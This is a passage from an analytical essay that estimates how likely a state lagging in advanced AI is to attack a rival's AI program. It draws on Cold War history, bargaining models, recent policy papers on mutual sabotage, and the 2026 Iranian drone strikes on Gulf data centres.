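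Accounts differ about how close the Soviet Union came to attacking China. Time's *Breaking with Moscow* contains extracts from the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use the largest Soviet bombs to end the Chinese threat for good. General Nikolai Ogarkov told Shevchenko in 1970 that he opposed even a limited strike because a bomb or two would not subdue China. The Soviet Union would then be stuck in an endless guerrilla war, which the extracts compare to the American experience in Vietnam.

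Shevchenko heard the story about Grechko from a colleague who had been at the leadership's discussion. Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, though they may have given more thought to a conventional one. He thinks the threats were mainly meant to bring China to the negotiating table. This seems more likely, since a government planning a surprise attack would have little reason to ask so many foreigners about it.

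The threats got Chinese leaders to agree to a meeting in September, but they also increased the danger of war. The leaders convinced themselves that the negotiations were cover for a surprise attack. In October, Mao and the rest of the central leadership left Beijing, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. A false alarm during those days could have started a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

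China did not trust its small arsenal to deter the Soviet Union, so it relied on its army and its population of 700 million. Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart that if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. Most Soviet military specialists did not expect Chinese missiles to survive a first strike, but they were very worried about a Chinese invasion of the Soviet Far East. The CIA thought Soviet leaders could not be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon. That doubt may have made them more cautious, but the recorded arguments are mostly about a long conventional war.

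American officials had the same worry about the Soviet army in 1950. A war can therefore be too destructive to start even without nuclear retaliation, especially against a very large country.

### Cuba and limited fighting

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is harder to reconcile with the view that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and putting missiles in Cuba was a quick way for the Soviets to catch up. According to Time, Shevchenko wrote that Khrushchev forced the plan on military and political leaders who did not want it. They preferred to build up Soviet forces at home, which was safer but would have taken years and used up money that Khrushchev had promised to spend on consumers.

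Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike and invasion that the Joint Chiefs wanted. He reportedly said afterwards that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. American leaders didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

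In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev took a great risk to improve his position and Kennedy took one to stop him, so the fear of nuclear war did not keep either from a dangerous confrontation. But it probably did help keep them from choosing war. Kennedy had a preventive motive, because the American lead in weapons was about to shrink, and his generals were proposing an attack, but he still looked for a settlement. Leaders who never choose war can still end up in one by accident. If each crisis like this had a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear war, five of them would have a 41% chance of producing at least one.

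Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other on a small scale. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and probably more than a thousand soldiers died. At Zhenbao in 1969, China attacked first even though its nuclear force was far weaker than the Soviet Union's, and Gerson finds that the nuclear balance had little to do with China's decision.

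These cases weaken the assumption that any attack on a nuclear power leads to massive retaliation, though none of them was a preventive war. A government might think it could bomb a rival's laboratory or missile base and keep the fighting limited. For such a strike, *f* could be much lower than 0.9, though the attacker would have to trust its rival to show restraint just after being bombed.

### What can the long peace prove?

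No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, unless China counts as a great power in Korea, where it fought the United States from 1950 to 1953. China had no nuclear weapons then, and American nuclear weapons alone did not deter it from attacking.

Counting from 1953, great powers have gone 73 years without fighting each other. By a rough count, they fought each other eight times between 1815 and 1945, or about once every 16 years. If such wars had kept starting at random at that rate, the chance of 73 years without one would be only about 1%. So something probably changed, but several things changed at about the same time. Two superpowers replaced a larger group of rivals, the United States formed lasting alliances in Europe and Asia, and the UN Charter outlawed most wars. Europeans also remembered two world wars. A single long peace can't show how much each of these mattered.

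There is even less evidence on preventive war in particular. Only a few pairs of great powers have both had nuclear weapons while the balance of power between them shifted greatly. If there have been three such pairs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no preventive war even if each pair had a 63% chance of one.

Private records are more useful than the count, but they are also hard to interpret. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain important American choices about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (Gavin 2019) adds that good historians are wary of the general lessons that policymakers want from them. The records do support the limited conclusion that leaders usually had several reasons not to attack, most of which applied before the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A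 secure second-strike capability adds another very strong reason, so a deliberate all-out preventive war is probably less likely between two states that have it than in any of the cases above.

Governments have not always expected that capability to last. American and Soviet officials never fully agreed among themselves that each country would remain vulnerable to the other, and both countries kept looking for weapons and strategies that would end their own vulnerability. A state that expects its rival to succeed, as some people fear could happen through advanced AI, has a new reason to act while it can still retaliate. The model assigns defeat a payoff of zero, never a negative one, so leaders who expected their country to be defenceless later might accept a war now that would not be worthwhile in the model.

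## Who expects a laggard to attack a leading AI program, and why?

Some writers on AI expect that a laggard, meaning a state behind the leader in advanced AI, will attack the leader's AI program, or at least threaten it, if it falls far enough behind. These forecasts are about AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. A laggard would have to act before that happened.

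Estimates of the danger that a laggard will attack a leading AI program vary widely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, at the low extreme.

### Three arguments that a laggard would attack

The best-known forecast is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, with methods from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates their argument as three premises, with the United States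 as the leader and China as the laggard:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage or attack American AI development.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The conclusion that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone is mainly a forecast that a threat will work. Like Debs and Monteiro's argument about visible weapons programs, it could be right even if nobody ever attacked.

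Delaney gives the premises credences of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones, so he thinks there is about a 25% chance that all three hold. His numbers imply a 42% chance that the first two hold, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These chances include outcomes short of war, because Delaney counts the second premise as true if sabotage delays American AI development by at least six months, which cyberattacks alone might do. He thinks missile strikes are much less likely than cyberattacks, and nuclear explosions high above the United States less likely still. The credences are rough judgments, and the 25% would become 15% if each were ten points lower, or 39% if each were ten points higher.

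Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against Americans who want to race to superintelligence. They accept the racers' first two premises for the sake of argument and add a third:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, because it could stop its rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do.
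3. A rival that saw such a project under way might think it could stop it with a limited attack, and might prefer that risk to being at the leader's mercy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing brings a serious risk of war, which they think could be avoided in only three ways. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have no reason to race against it. The leader might hide its project, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. This shows that the players found an attack plausible, but it is weaker evidence of what governments would do.

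A third argument, from Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, starts from Fearon's commitment problem:

1. A state that built superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney puts the chance above 50%.
2. Other states could then no longer punish it for breaking its promises.
3. Its rivals therefore can't rely on any promise it makes beforehand to share the benefits or leave them alone.
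4. They may prefer to fight first, even though both sides would do better if the leader could bind itself to share.

Delaney thinks private information makes this worse, because satellites can show how large a data centre is but not what the AI inside it can do.

Each argument shares a premise with the bargaining model and needs something more:

| Forecast | Premise it shares with the bargaining model | What else it needs |
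|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and co-authors | A state holds back from a visible program if its rival would attack before the program is finished | Sabotage works, and the leader backs down |
| Katzke and Futerman | A large, sudden power shift gives the declining state a reason to fight | The attacker expects the fighting to stay limited |
| Delaney | The rising state can't bind itself to be generous later | Superintelligence puts the leader beyond outside pressure |

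A decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme power shift possible, since it leaves the laggard with no chance of winning a later war. In the first section's worked example, a state facing such a shift would attack even with a small chance of winning today, but not if the war would destroy nine-tenths of the flow. So even if superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage, anyone predicting an attack must also show that the laggard would expect to keep the war limited.

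A reader who commented on Delaney's essay also rejected the alarming premise. After looking into the question, he put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage below 10%, because it is so hard to ensure that a rival can't retaliate. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more broadly that people overstate the advantage of being first, because armies adapt to each other and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily.

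### Would sabotage work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable, and they think MAIM clearly lacks four of them. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event that the victim can see coming and trace to its source, and both sides know what will follow. AI development has no such event, because a leader could advance in steps that were each too small to justify an attack, and its rival might not be able to tell how capable the leader's systems were.

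They are unsure about the other three features: whether a state could still hit back after an attack with advanced AI, whether sabotage would succeed, and whether humans would keep control of the AI. A leader could rebuild sabotaged data centres or move the work elsewhere. The laggard would also have to worry about retaliation, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

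A commenter under the article, apparently a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggested a red line of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The commenter argued that this would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, because coding agents do so much of the engineering. If so, a leader is approaching this line gradually, which is the problem Wildeford and Delaney described.

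Mazarr objects to MAIM on more practical grounds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence fast enough could block the attack meant to stop it. He adds that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, whereas under MAIM both sides would always be preparing to strike first, on unreliable intelligence.

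Some of these objections make an attack less likely, while others only make the threat of one less useful. If sabotage probably won't work, a laggard has less reason to try it. But if nobody knows where the red line is, the leader may cross it by accident, or the laggard may attack too early. Delaney can therefore doubt that mutual sabotage would keep the peace and still worry about war.

Mazarr's strongest claim is that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment will give one state complete dominance. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and don't think a moment of great strategic disadvantage is approaching. In the bargaining model too, a slow shift in power is less likely to lead to war. But Mazarr's argument is much weaker if AI research speeds itself up sharply, and he accepts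 that leaders who expected a sudden change might act on that belief even if they were wrong.

### Is the leader more likely to attack?

The low estimate comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

- what kind of power shift leaders expect
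- how well the available preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including demands it would make once it was stronger

Burdette and Demelash expect the danger of a preventive attack to be greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. These conditions are close to Levy's hypotheses about the preventive motive. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that a lot depends on whether leaders come to believe in powerful AI at all. A government that takes warnings about AI seriously has more reason to attack, which puts the people who give those warnings in an awkward position.

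Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about "preventive attacks", a wider category than wars.

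So they think the leader is more likely to attack than the laggard. Once the leader has AGI and a rival is about to get it, the leader is the declining state, because its monopoly is ending. It would also attack from a stronger position than a laggard could, which fits Levy's view that weaker states rarely start preventive wars. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking, which is a reason not to make too much of this argument.

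*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American think tank the Center for a New American Security, considers action by the present leader, the United States. Written by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, it recommends that American officials hold an exercise to work out under what circumstances and by what means they might act against a Chinese effort to build AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Neither its summary nor its recommendations mention military strikes.

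Press coverage of an online event with Stokes went further, reporting that the United States should start preparing for scenarios that called for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Preparing for a decision is different from recommending or predicting an attack, but a Chinese official who read the coverage might still be worried by it.

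Stokes also gives reasons for caution in the report. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China but does not guide Chinese AI policy the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If he is right, an American attack could target a program that would never have produced what the United States feared.

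### How much reassurance would a laggard need?

Delaney's argument is strongest if the laggard is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Patell and Guest point out that a real government might be unsure of at least three things: whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to gain one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. These doubts would reduce the reassurance the United States needs to offer, because it only has to keep the perceived danger below the level at which a rival would attack.

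An example with made-up numbers shows how much these doubts can matter. Suppose a laggard values its present position at 1, and values both nuclear war and domination by the leader at 0. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the leader's program and, independently, a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the laggard thinks waiting has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in domination.

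If the laggard is 80% sure of each of Patell and Guest's three points, it puts the danger at 51% and attacks. If the United States can lower only the laggard's estimate of the third, that the United States would abuse its power, from 80% to 50%, the danger falls to 32% and the laggard waits. A laggard certain of the first two points would wait only if its estimate of the third fell below 33%. One that thought each of the first two only 50% likely would need no reassurance, because the danger couldn't be more than 25%.

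Even partial reassurance is difficult. Patell and Guest explain that a promise has to hold after the United States is far stronger, when penalties that look large today might seem trivial. American leaders and their aims may also change. Public commitments put a country's reputation at stake, but voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI systems follow, and Delaney has a similar idea. China would still have to believe that the United States had not secretly built another system without those rules. The promise might not have to last forever, though, if China expected to catch up.

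Katzke and Futerman would rather prevent the power shift by having both countries agree not to build superintelligence and each check that the other complies. This resembles Chadefaux's bargaining over power and doesn't depend on trusting a dominant state. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 9, it should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so. The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone.

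### Protecting data centres

Burdette and Demelash propose making attacks less attractive by spreading out data centres, hardening them and building spares. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM centres on resilience, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

Supporters of deterrence by sabotage need AI programs to remain visible and vulnerable to rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but says they would be stable only if each side could see the other's program and sabotage it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see promise in deterrence, but warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile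 strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM might even want the United States to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could use a cyberattack instead of a missile.

Hardening seems the better choice for a state that only wants to avoid an attack, but it is probably safer if done well before anyone thinks superintelligence is close. Moving a data centre underground takes a long time, and a laggard watching the work could conclude that its chance to attack was disappearing.

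Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive war is likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and the paper finds it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over something that looks harmless. But if the rival's best AI systems were evidently improving themselves at an explosive rate, leaders might accept the kind of risk that Kennedy ran in the Cuban missile crisis.

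They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the tension there and could help turn a crisis into a war. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island. Such a war could include attacks on AI programs without being a preventive war over AI.

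## How much does the historical record say about such an attack?

No state has gone to war to stop another from building advanced AI, so an estimate has to start from past cases that resemble such an attack in some way. Here, an attack means that a nuclear-armed state sees a rival pulling ahead and openly uses military force against the rival's AI program when the two are not already at war. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage don't count, which is one reason to expect a lower figure than the 42% that Delaney's credences imply.

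### Four sets of past cases

| Past cases | Attacks | Cases | Estimated rate | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers in decline | 0 to 4 | 18 | 5% to 25% | 15% to 44% |
| Attempts to stop nuclear programs | 4 | 11 | 38% | 65% |
| Nuclear-armed rivals | 0 | about 10 | 8% | 26% |
| Weaker states whose stronger rival is pulling ahead | 1 | perhaps 20 | 9% | 22% |

The estimated rates come from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary peaceful case to the record. The last column gives the true rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing as few attacks as the record shows.

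Two of the case counts are rough. The count of nuclear-armed rivals reaches ten only if it includes pairs such as India and China or Britain and the Soviet Union. If we keep only the three or so pairs of great powers whose relative power shifted greatly, the estimate rises to 20%. The row for weaker states contains one attack, Japan's in 1941. Nobody has counted how many states were in a similar position, so the 20 is a guess. If there were 50, the estimate would be 4%.

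The great powers in decline are a poor match for a country that is behind in AI. Most were slipping slowly in economic rank, and many did not have to fear nuclear weapons. The attacks on nuclear programs are a closer match in one way, because the attacker wanted to stop a particular technology before it was ready. But all four attacks hit countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both can.

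A laggard facing an AI leader is weaker in the technology that matters, is falling further behind, and would be attacking a nuclear power. It therefore belongs in both of the last two rows, which have few cases in common. The best is probably the Soviet Union of the 1980s, which was falling behind the United States technologically, had a large nuclear arsenal, and retrenched. The Soviet Union of 1945–49 is also relevant because only its rival had a revolutionary weapon. It used spies and a crash program to get its own bomb, and did not attack.

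### How little ten zeros prove

With no attacks in ten cases, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an attack in the next case at 1/12, or about 8%. But if the true rate were 26%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no attacks in ten cases, so the record doesn't rule out that rate by the usual 95% standard.

Laplace's rule also starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which favors a high estimate of the chance of war. Someone who started as if they had already seen one attack in 20 cases would estimate one in 30, or about 3%, after adding these ten. The ten cases also contain less information than ten independent ones would, because the same few countries keep appearing in them.

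### A larger shift than any before

A decisive strategic advantage would be a larger and more lasting shift than any in the table, which should raise the estimate. In the first section's inequality, such an advantage reduces *p*₂, the laggard's later chance of winning, to zero. If δ is 0.9 and the laggard has an even chance of winning today, the condition for war becomes 0.5 > 0.1/(1 − *f*), so the laggard fights unless war would destroy at least 80% of the stakes. In the original example, where the chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.6, that threshold was 38%.

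The 80% threshold depends on the other numbers. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning would hold back if war destroyed half of the stakes. A very patient laggard (δ = 0.99) with even odds would fight unless war destroyed 98% of them. A nuclear war might well destroy more than 80%, so a forecast of attack still depends on the laggard expecting a limited war.

The laggard needs to be surer that the advantage is coming if it expects war to be more destructive. Suppose war would destroy half of the stakes, and the two sides are evenly matched and will stay so unless the leader gains a decisive advantage. The laggard then attacks only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the leader will succeed. If war would destroy 70% of the stakes, that chance must be more than 63%.

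*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a race to AGI in which the loser keeps almost nothing. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so the more damage retaliation would do, the more a first strike must gain to be worthwhile. The model assumes that the loser of the AGI race can't retaliate, which removes this restraint. But the argument is about why states would race recklessly, and a laggard that bombed the leader's data centres before AGI existed would still face the leader's nuclear weapons.

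### Fearon on why deterrence would survive

James Fearon, whose 1995 article is the starting point of the bargaining model, doubts that AGI would bring a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. He argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that such an advantage would require either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

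A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, the rival could add decoys, and nobody could rehearse the attack on the real target, so even a superintelligent system would struggle to estimate the chance of success. In a made-up example, a plan with a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, has only a 37% chance of going perfectly. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani agree in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that near-certainty would be extremely hard to reach. A strike that was 95% effective against 600 warheads would leave 30, and they think even that level of success would not change the stakes.

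A defence would also have to stop nuclear weapons that don't arrive by missile. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Fearon thinks a frightened state could sneak small nuclear devices into its rival's territory the same way and hide them there. He seems to doubt that AGI would detect every one of them.

Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. He argues that even enormous economic growth would not let an AI leader conquer a nuclear-armed laggard. If so, the laggard's future is much better than *p*₂ = 0 implies, and it has less reason to fight. However, he expects AGI to help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, and he accepts that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could be dangerous.

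Others think the leader could outpace these countermeasures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of a new class of American missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, so a laggard that needed a new deterrent in two years might not get one. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that automated design and production could make missile defence cheap. A dollar spent on missiles now forces the defender to spend about ten, but if interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could afford to build more interceptors.

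Cheap interceptors wouldn't stop a smuggled bomb, and the laws of physics keep submarines hard to find for now, according to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026). Fearon seems to have the stronger technical argument, at least for the next several years.

In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, however, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is really approaching. Fearon's argument therefore lowers the estimate only to the extent that the laggard's leaders accept it. Mueller thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely in any case, and worries more about each side fearing the other's first strike during a crisis.

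### Hidden progress, close followers and spare data centres

In 1949, American aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts no equivalent signal for AI, and adds that some senior American officials at first refused to believe even the evidence from the filters. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

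A laggard has no clear deadline, which could lower the estimate, but it may attack on suspicion, which could raise it. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in that volume, thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. The lack of a clear deadline probably lowers the risk of an open military attack a little.

A rival's chance of catching up lowers the risk of an attack more. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that rivals can extract the logic of publicly released American models without breaking into anything. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely, let the Americans reach AGI first, and then put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy. This applies less to Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more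 reason than China to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend, as Mazarr does, making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter attacks. Missiles could destroy buildings, but the trained models can be copied elsewhere beforehand. Mueller warns that an attacker can choose among laboratories, chip factories, power lines and the researchers themselves, so protecting some of them may only redirect the attack. He also notes that a poor chance of success doesn't deter an attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying. That applies much more to a cyberattack than to a missile strike on a nuclear power.

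### What games and models add

RAND, which published Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, has since published Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which models the race between the United States and China to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage no matter what the other does, so both choose it. In the model, "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds shared risks, such as losing control of the AI.

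Repeated play makes matters worse, which is surprising because in many such games the prospect of future rounds helps players cooperate. But the model doesn't measure how often governments would choose sabotage, since its players choose it because of the payoffs Root gave them. Sabotage can also fall well short of a military attack.

Exercises with human players have a similar limit. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have run since 2019. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which supports Mueller's point about beliefs.

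### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

At least one state has been willing to attack data centres. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

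The attacks put two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region out of service. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). Services were still disrupted ten days later, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the site in Bahrain because it did work for the American military (*Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The military does use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

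These attacks are weak evidence about preventive war. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* recounts that the drones were part of a barrage Iran fired at several Gulf states in response to American and Israeli strikes the day before. Iran was choosing targets in a war that had already begun, so adding data centres risked much less than starting a war would have. Its stated aim was to hurt the American military now, and these facilities mostly served ordinary businesses. The Emirates and Bahrain also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

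Suppose we thought Iran had a 60% chance of hitting data centres in this war if governments are generally willing to attack AI programs preventively, and a 50% chance if they aren't. Someone who previously thought there was an 8% chance that governments are generally willing should now raise it to a little over 9%. The attacks are better evidence that cheap drones can put a data centre out of service for days, and that governments now see such buildings as military targets.

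### Putting the numbers together

A rough calculation can combine the record and the adjustments. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the laggard's leaders will come to believe their rival is about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage. If they do, suppose the chance of attack is 26%, the highest rate compatible with the ten nuclear-armed rivals. This is below the 38% for nuclear programs, as it should be when the target can retaliate. If they don't, suppose the chance is one in 30, the more sceptical estimate. The overall chance of attack is then about 9%.

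The one in four is a guess. Lowering it to one in ten cuts the overall chance from 9% to 6%, and raising it to six in ten increases the chance to 17%. The estimate could also be too low because some rising states held back for fear of attack and so never entered the record. The effect is probably small here, since the United States and China are both much harder to attack than most of those states were. Limited strikes should account for most of the 9%, because a laggard that expected a full-scale war would have much less reason to attack.

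### What should change the estimate

| Observation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The laggard's leaders privately describe the race as having a deadline | Raises it, more than anything else here |
| AI research speeds itself up and the gap between the two states widens quickly | Raises it |
| The leader shows that it can track missile submarines or stop most missiles | Raises it sharply |
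| The leader suddenly moves its main AI work into secret or underground sites | Raises it for a while |
| The laggard's best models stay a few months behind | Lowers it |
| The two states let each other check limits on their AI programs | Lowers it |

Public speeches are less useful than private ones, since a government may exaggerate its alarm to get money for its own AI program or to frighten the leader into slowing down. Even a lead held by private companies may worry other governments. Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote.

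Attacks on data centres during a war over Taiwan would be like Iran's and should be counted separately. Years without an attack should change the estimate very little as long as the lagging state's leaders see no deadline. If only a tenth of the 9% risk falls in the next year, a year without an attack lowers the estimate to about 8%.
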